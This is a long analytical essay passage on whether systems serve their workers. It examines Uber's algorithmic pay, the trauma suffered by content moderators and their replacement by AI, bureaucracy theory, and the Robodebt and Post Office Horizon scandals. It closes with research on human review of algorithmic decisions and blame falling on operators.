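The surplus that Chen and colleagues measured exists because a company that pays everyone the same rate pays many drivers more than they would have accepted. In the example with three hours, suppose the company worked out the driver's reservation wages and offered $10 for the first hour and $15 for the second. The driver would still be willing to work both hours and would have the same record of accepted trips, but the $15 benefit would go to the company. The driver would still be better off with flexible hours than with a fixed shift, but no better off driving than staying at home.

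Uber seems interested in moving partly in this direction. Its chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting trips at drivers based on their preferences and behavior, with a focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could partly mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, which would be good for everyone. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports a less friendly interpretation by two research teams, who documented how algorithmic pay finds the minimum a worker will accept. According to Sellers, the practice has gone furthest in the United States.

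The Oxford data gives this interpretation only mixed support. Drivers whose hourly pay held up after dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered, whereas we would expect drivers who accept almost anything to have lost the most if Uber were paying them less. But accepting more trips also reduces unpaid waiting, so this finding doesn't rule the interpretation out. Drivers who joined after the change earned more per hour than existing drivers. In India, too, an interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* said that workers often complain that newcomers get more orders and better pay. A company might favor newcomers because it still has to win them over, while experienced drivers have shown that they will stay. But newcomers may also earn more because of where and when they work.

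Courts may soon consider the question. In September 2026, an affiliate of Worker Info Exchange filed a collective action in Amsterdam on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026). The affiliate commissioned the consultancy Oxera, which estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their real hourly pay had fallen by £3.44. Oxera estimated that affected Dutch drivers had lost €7,500 a year since 2022. The fall in UK hourly pay is close to the £3.14 in the Oxford audit, but it is a claimant's estimate, and Worker Info Exchange also helped to collect the audit's data. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

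A similar dispute in the United States concerns why drivers aren't gaining from higher fares. Chemello (2026), in *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*, reports that Uber blames rising insurance costs, but says studies show this is not the full explanation. Insurance costs could explain why Uber keeps more of each fare without making more profit, but not any differences in what two drivers are offered for the same trip. Finding out how often such differences occur, and whether the lower offers go to the drivers most likely to accept them, would require records of the offers that drivers accepted, refused or never saw. Uber has those records, but a driver deciding whether to accept a trip does not.

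## Content moderators: whether sharing the aim is enough

Content moderators, who decide which posts a social media platform takes down, are more likely to believe in the purpose of their work than Uber drivers, who can work for years without caring whether the company gains market share. Trevin Brownie moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company. In CorpWatch's *Kenyan Court Orders Facebook Moderation Contractor to Pay Its Workers Back Wages*, he argues that social networks could not exist without moderators, and that "we are sacrificing (ourselves) for our community and for the world". He also thinks moderators deserve better treatment.

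Many moderators seem to feel as he does. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 311 moderators at TaskUs, another outsourcing company. On questions about how much satisfaction they got from helping people, new moderators averaged 44.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, where anything above 41 counts as high. TaskUs employs the researchers, and enjoying helping people isn't the same as sharing a platform's objective. Still, few workforces have a better claim to share at least their system's declared aim, so moderators are a good test of whether a system serves the people in it when they share its aim.

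### From a flagged post to a moderator's screen

On a large platform, moderation typically works like this:

1. Software scans new posts, and users report others. The software removes the clearest violations by itself and sends doubtful ones to a queue.
2. The queue passes each post to a moderator, ideally one who knows the language.
3. The moderator decides whether the post breaks the platform's rules, and which rule it breaks.
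4. An auditor rechecks a sample of these decisions, and the moderator has to keep the error rate low.
5. A time target sets how many posts the moderator should get through.
6. A contract fixes what the platform pays for the work. Often the platform's contractor, and not the platform, employs the moderators.

An ordinary user may come across a video of a killing once in several years. The harm to moderators starts with the queue, which collects such videos from millions of users and sends them to the same few people. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift.

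The audit and the time target make it harder for moderators to protect themselves. A moderator could stop a video early, but the last few seconds may determine which rule it breaks, and an auditor may catch the mistake. She could also take time to recover. If she needed five minutes after each of 20 bad posts in a seven-hour shift, the breaks would take 100 minutes, or 24% of the shift, and the contractor would need about 31% more moderators to get through the same queue. The contractor would pay for the breaks immediately, whereas an injury may appear only after the moderator has left. The moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey had been in the job for 21 months on average.

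Outsourcing widens the gap between the people who set the pace of work and those who deal with the consequences. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated for Sama in Nairobi, is suing Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, his lawyers say that Sama's moderators worked in Facebook's internal systems and that Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement. Meta's lawyers reply that the company "was not and has never been his employer".

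According to the same page, Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended its pay by saying that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets". This is close to saying that Sama set wages by what its workers could earn elsewhere in Nairobi. Such a wage compensates people for the risk of the work only if they know about the risk when they accept the job. Motaung claims in legal filings that Sama advertised the jobs under titles such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content.

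### How many moderators the work harms

Motaung's diagnoses include post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and severe depression. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes another moderator with PTSD, seen at a hospital in Barcelona. Such cases are good evidence that moderation can injure people, but poor evidence of how often it does, because moderators who sue are more likely to be ill than their colleagues, and doctors write case reports only about those who are ill.

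Surveys are better for estimating how common distress is, although a questionnaire can't diagnose anyone. Two peer-reviewed studies from 2025 followed different approaches:

| | Spence and DeMarco | Savio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160 of about 200 moderators at a company serving the entertainment industry | 311 moderators at TaskUs, 131 of whom completed all three surveys |
| Design | One anonymous survey | Surveys after about 2, 8 and 14 months in the job |
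| Comparison group | None, only published figures for other populations | None |
| Main result | 24% had moderate to severe distress | Trauma symptoms were stable, and burnout rose slightly |

Spence and DeMarco compare their 24% with 17% in a study of students. They also report an average distress score of 10.7 out of 40, compared with 4.7 in a study of the general population. These comparisons are loose, because most of the moderators were men and most lived in Asia, while the other studies covered different kinds of people at different times. In a random sample of 160, chance alone could move the 24% by nearly 7 percentage points either way.

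Comparing moderators with one another is more informative. Those who saw content they found distressing every day scored 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. An earlier online survey found a similar pattern. But this measure of exposure depends on what each moderator finds distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more posts distressing. Part of the gap may therefore exist because distress increases reported exposure.

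The surveys are probably biased in both directions. The earlier online survey found moderate to severe distress in 35% of moderators, but people hurt by the job may have been more likely to answer. Spence and DeMarco largely avoided that problem by getting answers from 80% of a company's moderators, but they could not reach people who had already quit, perhaps because of the work. A reasonable guess is that between a quarter and a third of working moderators have at least moderate distress, though some of them would have had it in any job.

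### Whether counselling and better tools have made the job safe

Companies now offer moderators counselling, paid breaks and software that blurs images. If these measures work, the injuries may be limited to an earlier period when platforms didn't understand the risks.

Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from other people's suffering), but not significantly less distress overall. This may understate the benefit, because people probably seek help when they feel worst. Forty percent of the moderators thought the service had improved their mental health, but 31% had at least some worry about whether it was confidential, and those who worried were considerably more distressed than the rest. A moderator may reasonably hesitate to tell a counsellor paid by her employer that she can't cope with the job.

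One result from the same survey favors the companies. Of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved since they moved. Spence and DeMarco did not expect this and suggest it may be because the company had designed a separate wellbeing service for moderators.

TaskUs does more than most companies. It screens people before hiring them and holds regular training sessions in paid time. Attendance was 80–90%. Savio and colleagues found no significant rise in trauma symptoms over the study, even though the job involved highly graphic material. Burnout rose by about 1 point on a scale from 10 to 50. They had no control group because they thought it unethical to deny some moderators the program. The stable scores could therefore reflect the training, the screening or some moderators leaving.

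The published averages give some reason to worry about the people who left. At the second survey, burnout averaged 17.7 among the 131 moderators who later completed the third. The averages imply a score of about 19.4 among the 180 who did not. Their trauma symptoms were also higher, at about 22.3 compared with 20.4. The differences are modest, and some of the 180 hadn't been in the job long enough for a third survey. But if the moderators who were doing worst tended to drop out, the remaining scores would look stable even if the work was wearing people down.

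The evidence on tools is mixed too. Savio and colleagues cite experiments in which blurring images reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. In another experiment, moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported more stress.

Limiting exposure may be more promising, because in Spence and DeMarco's survey almost all the difference in distress was between daily exposure and anything less frequent. Suppose three moderators see distressing posts on all five days of the week and each scores 4.7 points higher as a result, about 14 points in total. If 15 moderators each took one of those days instead and scored 0.2 points higher, the total would be 3. The calculation assumes that exposure causes the difference and that weekly exposure is no worse than the survey's combined weekly and monthly group.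 If so, a company could prevent much of the harm by rotating its staff, though it would have to train more people to handle the worst material.

These measures have probably made the job safer, though nobody has shown that they make it safe. At the best employers, the job may be tolerable for most people. Many of the measures also help the contractor by reducing sick leave and turnover, so adopting them is weak evidence that the contractor values moderators' health for its own sake.

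### Who pays for the injuries

Lawsuits can make a company pay for moderators' injuries. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a US class action by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered about 11,000 people who had worked for Facebook's contractors. Each was due at least $1,000, and those with diagnoses could claim more. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether it had harmed anyone.

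The money comes to about $4,600 per moderator before legal fees. A company that expected to pay that much for each moderator, and gave their health no weight, would buy any protection that saved more in claims than it cost, and no others. Liability therefore improves moderators' treatment the same way a better outside option does, by making it more expensive for the company to neglect them.

The main question in the Kenyan cases is whether Meta has to bear that cost at all. Motaung sued in May 2022. He says Sama fired him after he tried to form a union, while Sama says he had bullied and coerced colleagues. In January 2023, Sama told its other Facebook moderators they would lose their jobs, and about 185 of them sued too. Sama blamed economic conditions, according to DW's *Kenya: Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*, but the moderators believe the companies were punishing them for organizing.

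Facebook still needed moderators in Africa, so it gave the work to another contractor, Majorel. NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the "true employer" of 260 moderators* reports that text messages from Majorel's recruiters show the recruiters had instructions not to hire anyone from Sama. Facebook couldn't run without moderators, but if the report is right, its need for them did not protect Sama's moderators, because another company could recruit and train new ones to replace them all at once.

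In June 2023, a Nairobi judge made an interim ruling that Meta was the moderators' true employer. In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the moderators, celebrated the ruling as probably the first of its kind. Mediation failed later that year, and in September 2024 Meta lost its appeal against facing trial in Kenya. The moderators were then seeking $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

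The case had still not reached a full hearing in April 2026, when the court ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to appear for cross-examination (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The moderators dispute the director's sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its system had no surveillance features. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators have filed a separate claim for 3.6 billion shillings.

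In November 2026, The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, demanded compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the group's argument that outsourcing leaves injured workers pursuing a contractor while the company that benefited from their work takes no responsibility. More than four years after Motaung sued, the moderators have borne most of the burden themselves.

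### Training a replacement

When a moderator removes a post, the decision can also become a labelled example from which software learns to judge similar posts. The moderator's pay covers the hour of work, but the example stays useful after the moderator has left. A moderator who dislikes this can do little alone, because auditors would notice deliberate mistakes and thousands of other people label the same kinds of posts.

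Suppose a moderator's review of a post costs a platform 10 cents, and a wrong decision costs it $2 in complaints and lost users. If moderators never made mistakes, the platform would save money by letting the software decide whenever its chance of error was below 5%, because 5% of $2 is 10 cents. If moderators get 3% of these posts wrong, the threshold rises to 8%. Each batch of labelled examples brings more posts under the threshold, so fewer reach the moderators' queue.

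The same kind of labor also trains general AI models. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) describes underpaid Kenyan workers who do it, and the moderators' union formed in Nairobi in 2023 included people who had worked for OpenAI. It is hard to tell how much today's moderation software was trained on the work of the particular people it is replacing, because companies seldom disclose their training data in that detail.

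The replacement of moderators with AI is well documented. Meta announced more advanced AI moderation in March 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage in which employees told the Guardian that some teams had lost half or two thirds of their people. TikTok is also cutting moderators as it moves to what Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, calls AI-first moderation. Workers it dismissed are fighting back.

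Some job losses in the industry don't belong on this list. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) describes redundancies after a contract ended, which can happen for many reasons. Sama had also left content moderation three years earlier, so these people probably did other work for Meta.

Meta's stated reason is that the software is better at the job. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's claim that in recent tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Some Meta employees call the result a mess. They say that the software struggles with nuance, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Both accounts could be true. If people made mistakes equally often on all posts, and the software made 20% fewer mistakes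 on nine tenths of the posts and 50% more on the rest, it would still make 13% fewer overall.

Concern for moderators' health can be a reason to automate their work, so replacing them isn't in itself evidence that a platform doesn't serve them. In the example above, a platform that counted each review as doing 5 cents' worth of harm to the moderator would raise the 5% threshold to 7.5%, and the software would take over more posts. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that people disapprove when moderation traumatizes workers, and then complain about lost jobs when AI does it instead.

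A platform that gave weight to moderators' interests would also care what happened to them afterward. It might use the software first on the most graphic posts, keep paying for treatment after people left, or train moderators for other jobs. Retraining would need some care, since some of the new jobs carry similar risks. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes the work of red-teamers, who repeatedly provoke AI models into producing harmful material to find the models' weaknesses, and have to document what they see.

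### What is left of the second premise

The second premise was that people take part willingly, so they share the system's objective. Uber's drivers gave reason to doubt this. The premise is much more plausible for moderators who want to protect users, at least if protecting users is part of the platform's real objective, but the work still harms some of them.

The problem would remain even if Meta cared only about protecting users. A defender might say that these moderators don't share the platform's real objective, since perhaps they want safe users while Meta wants users who keep coming back. But suppose Meta does want only safe users, its test results are right, and the software makes fewer mistakes. A moderator who wants users to be safe then has a reason to welcome her own replacement. If a faster queue spares more users from seeing a killing, she also has a reason to accept a time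 target that makes her ill. These reasons get stronger the more completely she shares the objective, and nothing in the objective counts against them unless it also includes her interests.

A moderator who shares the aim may even be easier to neglect, because she may stay in a job she would otherwise leave. Brownie believed in the work but also thought that moderators were owed something for it, and he and his colleagues have had to go to court over what they are owed. The four-premise argument succeeds for people like him only if they have some control over how the system treats them, for example by setting the time target or deciding who sees the worst posts.

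## Officials: whether a post inside the system gives control over it

Content moderators have little say over the queues and time targets that harm them. Officials would be expected to have more say, because many have secure jobs and a duty to give honest advice, and they decide cases in the state's name. The argument's third premise, that the people who do a system's work steer it, should hold in a government office if it holds anywhere.

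### Weber's official and Merton's rule

Max Weber, the German sociologist whose account of bureaucracy became the standard one, would have doubted that a post inside a system gives an official control over it. The official in his *Economy and Society* (1922) is a salaried expert with a fixed area of responsibility, who works from written files, applies general rules and answers to a superior. Weber compared such officials to small cogs in a machine that determines where they go. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he said that officials should object to an order they think is wrong but, if the superior insists, carry it out as conscientiously as if they agreed with it.

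Weber saw that a minister is an amateur compared with trained officials, and that officials add to their power by keeping what they know secret. But a bureaucracy can be hard to control from outside even if most of the people in it control very little.

In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the American sociologist Robert Merton explained how goal displacement happens. An office needs its staff to behave predictably, so it trains and rewards them for following the rules. They come to value the rules for their own sake, and then apply them even when doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's plane over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the United States.

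### From the counter to the code

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) gives the premise much better support. Lipsky, a political scientist, studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. Legislators can't foresee every case, supervisors can't watch every conversation, and there is never enough time for everyone, so staff have to choose whom to believe, whom to hurry and which rules to enforce. Lipsky argued that these choices add up to the policy people experience. For example, if the law requires benefit claimants to look for work, and one office accepts two job applications a week while another demands ten, claimants at the two offices face different policies.

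Lipsky's staff still mostly choose how to pursue goals that others have set, but their choices matter a great deal to the people they deal with. Software can take those choices away. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced this change in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. At first, an official decides each case from a file. Later, the official types the facts into a form, and the computer limits the possible answers. Finally, the computer decides, and the remaining staff build the software, manage the process or answer questions from the public. The designers, lawyers and analysts who turn the law into code now have the discretion that officials once had.

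A police officer can let off a driver who is rushing to a hospital, but can also let off friends. Replacing the officer with a speed camera prevents both, so the change has some benefit. But automating decisions also makes errors affect more cases. If one of 500 caseworkers misreads a rule, about one case in 500 may go wrong, while a designer who misreads it can get every case wrong. The caseworkers may be the first to notice, and it then matters a great deal whether anyone listens to them.

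### What Robodebt's compliance officers knew

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019, and nobody with the power to stop it listened. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits offices, used the scheme to reclaim benefits from people it suspected of hiding earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

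Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and claimed a benefit from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The software would average the earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight across the whole year and treat that amount as unreported income in each fortnight on benefit. The student would owe money unless they could prove they had earned nothing in those fortnights, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

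Compliance officers used to prevent this kind of mistake. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection of passages from the official inquiry, they looked at the file, talked to the recipient and asked employers for information before deciding whether a debt existed. The new process was meant to run almost entirely online, without staff if possible. One worker told a journalist that officers weren't even allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided.

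The department had reason to know that averaging didn't work. In 2014 its own analysis found that over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff had calculated by hand, though some of the differences may have been small. The Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) traces what happened to a series of warnings from inside the government:

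| When | Who gave the warning | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 and early 2015 | Officials and lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law | Human Services removed the mention of averaging from its proposal, but still planned to use it |
| 2015 | Staff running a pilot, in which about 60% of recipients did not respond | A manager kept the results from going to the department's head in writing |
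| 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Taylor's managers heard it, but briefings to the minister left out staff concerns |
| Early 2017 | Taylor again, writing to the department's head | The head passed it to the part of the department that ran the scheme |
| August 2018 | A law firm that Social Services had consulted | Its advice stayed in draft for over a year |

Taylor did what Weber thought an official should do, except that she would not pretend to agree. In 2016, she wrote that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In January 2017, the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that the way they assessed income and calculated debts had not changed. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor replied that Campbell was being misled, and described herself as a loyal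 employee who had only ever raised concerns internally.

Campbell later testified that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had sent them to the "relevant line area" rather than to the department's lawyers, according to The Northern Daily Leader. Senior officials met Taylor and told her they were considering her suggestions. Taylor retired in July 2017, and the scheme ran for more than two years after that.

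### Why the warnings stopped

The warnings mostly went to people who had promised that the scheme would succeed. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion, and managers measured success by how many reviews they completed and how much money they saved. The purpose of checking benefits is to pay people the right amount, so putting these measures in its place was a kind of goal displacement. Merton expected to find this in rule-bound clerks, but at Human Services it occurred among senior managers, while a compliance officer still remembered both the purpose and the rule.

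Officials well above Taylor's level also feared giving bad news. In January 2017, while Campbell was away, the acting head asked for legal advice on averaging. The royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, found in 2023 that Campbell told staff to stop preparing the advice because of concern that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might learn that the scheme was unlawful. It also found that the department's chief lawyer did not recommend outside advice because she knew her superiors didn't want it. Andrew Podger, a former head of the public service commission, told The Canberra Times that senior officials had become less willing to give frank advice, partly because department heads, who used to have permanent posts, now serve five-year terms.

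The division of work between the two departments made it easier for officials to leave the problem to someone else. Paul McBride, a senior official at Social Services, had helped advise Human Services in 2014 that robodebt could not go ahead. According to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was ‘double-crossed’ on legality of robodebt* (2023), he told the commission that when he learned it had gone ahead, he did not have the authority to intervene. He may have been right, but the commission found that he could at least have told his department's head or minister, and did not.

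Some officials did influence the system because they controlled what ministers and watchdogs knew about the work, which Taylor, who did the work, could not do. The anti-corruption commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee, and that a deputy head of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both serious corrupt conduct, but did not refer either person to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in court. It found that the other four people it investigated, including Campbell, had not been corrupt. A separate inquiry found that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times and her successor 13 times, according to SBS.

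### Staff and recipients

The scheme hurt both its staff and the people it made decisions about, but in different ways. Some staff told the commission they had heard suicide attempts over the phone, and one reported a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. A social worker testified that senior officers answered her reports of distress with "So sad, too bad", according to The Canberra Times. The commission cautioned that such accounts might not be typical. The staff kept their wages, and nobody accused them of owing money.

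The recipients were worse off. The government raised A$1.76 billion in debts against about 443,000 people. The commission examined a few suicides and was confident that there had been others. The government later repaid A$746 million and cancelled the remaining debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people will share it. That is an average of A$3,800 each. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should start before 2027.

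The commission estimated that the scheme also lost money, saving A$406 million but costing A$971 million to run and wind up, before the latest settlement. Listening to Taylor would therefore have helped the budget as well as recipients and staff.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Two are to consult front-line staff properly and give them better ways to provide feedback, and another is to have senior managers spend time doing front-line work. These would make someone like Taylor more likely to be heard, but none would let her stop a debt she believes is false.

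### Horizon: when the operator becomes the suspect

In the British Post Office's Horizon affair, the staff were also the people accused of owing money, whereas in Robodebt the two groups were mostly separate. The government owns the Post Office, but self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches, often after putting their own savings into the shop. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu.

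At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figures. If a branch received £2,000 in cash and the software recorded the delivery twice, Horizon would show £2,000 more than the branch had, just as it would if someone had stolen £2,000. The sub-postmaster could recount the money, but couldn't see enough of the underlying data to find the second entry.

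The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office treated a shortfall on Horizon as a real loss and expected the sub-postmaster to pay it or disprove it. People who couldn't do either sometimes signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office could then prosecute them for false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000 and followed its instructions, but the shortfall doubled. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a trial for theft. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

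Many sub-postmasters recall the helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems. The Post Office could not run without sub-postmasters as a group, but each of them faced it alone and believed the fault must be their own. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003, brought others together, and 555 of them sued. In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser compared the Post Office's defense of the older Horizon system to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

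A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that the system's data was accurate. About 1,000 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and the inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the affair. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

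Redress has been slow. The 555 settled for £57.75 million in 2019, but legal and funding costs left them only about £20,000 each, and the government later had to set up another scheme for them. By mid-2025, total payments across the schemes had passed £1 billion, and Williams estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes the claims process as still adversarial. In June 2026, a committee of MPs asked ministers to clear the remaining claims in the largest scheme by the end of the year and told Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The benefits department also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with the Post Office's help, and its review of those cases is running late, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars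 belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

Sub-postmasters ran their branches in almost every ordinary sense, hiring the assistants, serving the customers and locking up at night. But they could not correct the accounts, which determined what they owed and whether they went to prison.

### Whether reviewers correct algorithms

A common remedy for automated mistakes is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. The Australian government tried a version of this in 2017 by requiring a manual step before the software calculated a debt by averaging. The scheme remained unlawful because the person at that step could apply the same false assumption as the software. In the following years, the department still used averaging for about 52% to 66% of the debts it raised.

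In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that a reviewer's presence can make a bad algorithm look acceptable. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

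Part of the difficulty is that when an algorithm is usually right, even a fairly accurate reviewer can add more errors than they correct. Suppose an algorithm gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those errors but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions fixes 10 cases and introduces about 20 new errors, leaving about 30 wrong decisions.

Experiments suggest this is a real problem, at least when the algorithm is good. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. In a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's research center, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with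 advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. People did not follow an algorithm's advice any more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, they followed both kinds of advice more when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants showed no such tendency, perhaps because they took part soon after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits.

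The best evidence for human review comes from a real office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers who screen reports of child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller's report and could look up the family's records, whereas many of the people in the experiments had little to go on except the case summary and the algorithm's advice.

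### The nearest human takes the blame

Being in the loop can also expose the reviewer to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, even one who had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

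In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American safety investigators found that the software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the software was driving. The backup driver was looking at a phone, which the investigators considered the probable cause of the crash. They also found that Uber had done too little to supervise its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

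The backup driver was partly to blame, so this is not a pure case of a crumple zone. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that usually works and react within seconds when it doesn't, which people do badly. The sub-postmasters are a clearer example because many of them had made no mistake. Blaming them protected the reputations of Horizon and the Post Office for years. When an organization adds a reviewer to its software without giving the reviewer time, information or power, the reviewer mainly serves to take the blame.

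### Bureaucracies that serve their staff

Many people complain that bureaucracies exist for the benefit of those who work in them, and Lipsky's research partly supports this. Staff with too many clients find ways to make the job bearable, such as limiting opening hours, favoring easy cases or teaching clients not to ask for much. Clients lose time as a result. But Lipsky saw these habits largely as a response to impossible workloads, and they don't give caseworkers control over the purpose of their work.

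The economist William Niskanen made a stronger claim in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that officials want larger budgets, which bring pay, prestige and power, and that they know the true cost of their work while the politicians who fund them do not. The office can then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose that a minister values *Q* thousand safety inspections at 100*Q* − *Q*² thousand dollars, and that each inspection costs $60:

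| Inspections | Worth to the minister | Cost | Minister's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 40,000 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million | $0 |

The minister would do best with 20,000 inspections. The office offers 40,000 or none, and the minister has no reason to refuse, so the office gets twice the budget. Like the ride-hailing driver, the minister gets just enough to accept.

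The evidence for this model is mixed. Patrick Dunleavy, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), objected that senior officials gain little from a larger budget if most of it goes to contractors or benefit claimants, and that they often prefer interesting work close to power. Niskanen himself later emphasized the part of the budget that officials can spend as they like. Robodebt fits his general picture of self-interested officials better than his claim about budgets. Human Services volunteered a plan to cut benefit payments by billions, and its senior officials lost nothing by it and pleased their minister.

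There is better evidence that public employees can use politics to make a system serve them. Sarah Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, compared American school districts that elect their boards on the same day as other offices with districts that hold separate, low-turnout elections. Teachers' unions have more influence when turnout is low, and the districts with separate elections paid experienced teachers over 3% more. So some public bodies serve their staff to a degree. But these teachers gained their influence by voting and organizing, which they could do without changing how they taught.

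### When insiders do steer

The cases suggest that doing the work gives people control only if they also have information, the authority to stop something, and protection when they object:

| | Information | Authority to stop | Protection for dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt compliance officer | Good, though rules limited checks | None over the scheme | Weak |
| Sub-postmaster | Poor, and mostly from Horizon itself | None | Very weak, since objecting could cost them the branch |
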